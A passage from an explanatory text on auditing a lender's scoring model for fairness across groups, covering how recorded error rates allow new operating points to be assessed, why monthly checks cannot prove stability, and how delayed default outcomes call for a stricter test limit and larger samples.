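An auditor who has recorded the model's own F and T for each group can assess a new operating point without collecting new outcomes. For example, if the lender wants to lend less, it could refuse a random fifth of the people it now accepts in each group. Each group's rates would fall from (0.28, 0.68) to (0.224, 0.544), and a gap of 5 points would shrink to 4. If the lender moves cutoffs on a full score, the auditor would also need the ROC curves from the audit.

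Passing these monthly checks does not prove that F and T are stable, because a change in the mix of features can look like a change in base rates. The lender therefore has to keep collecting outcomes throughout the year, including those of applicants it accepted by coin flip.

The outcomes also arrive late. If it takes 18 months to establish that a borrower has not defaulted, a certificate issued today describes people who applied at least 18 months ago, and that evidence will be at least two and a half years old when the certificate expires a year later. The auditor can allow for this by testing against a stricter limit. If the gap might plausibly grow by 2 points over that time, the limit has to be 3 points instead of 5. The auditor would then need about 4,100 repayers per group, instead of 1,500, for an 80 per cent chance of passing on T when the true gap is zero.
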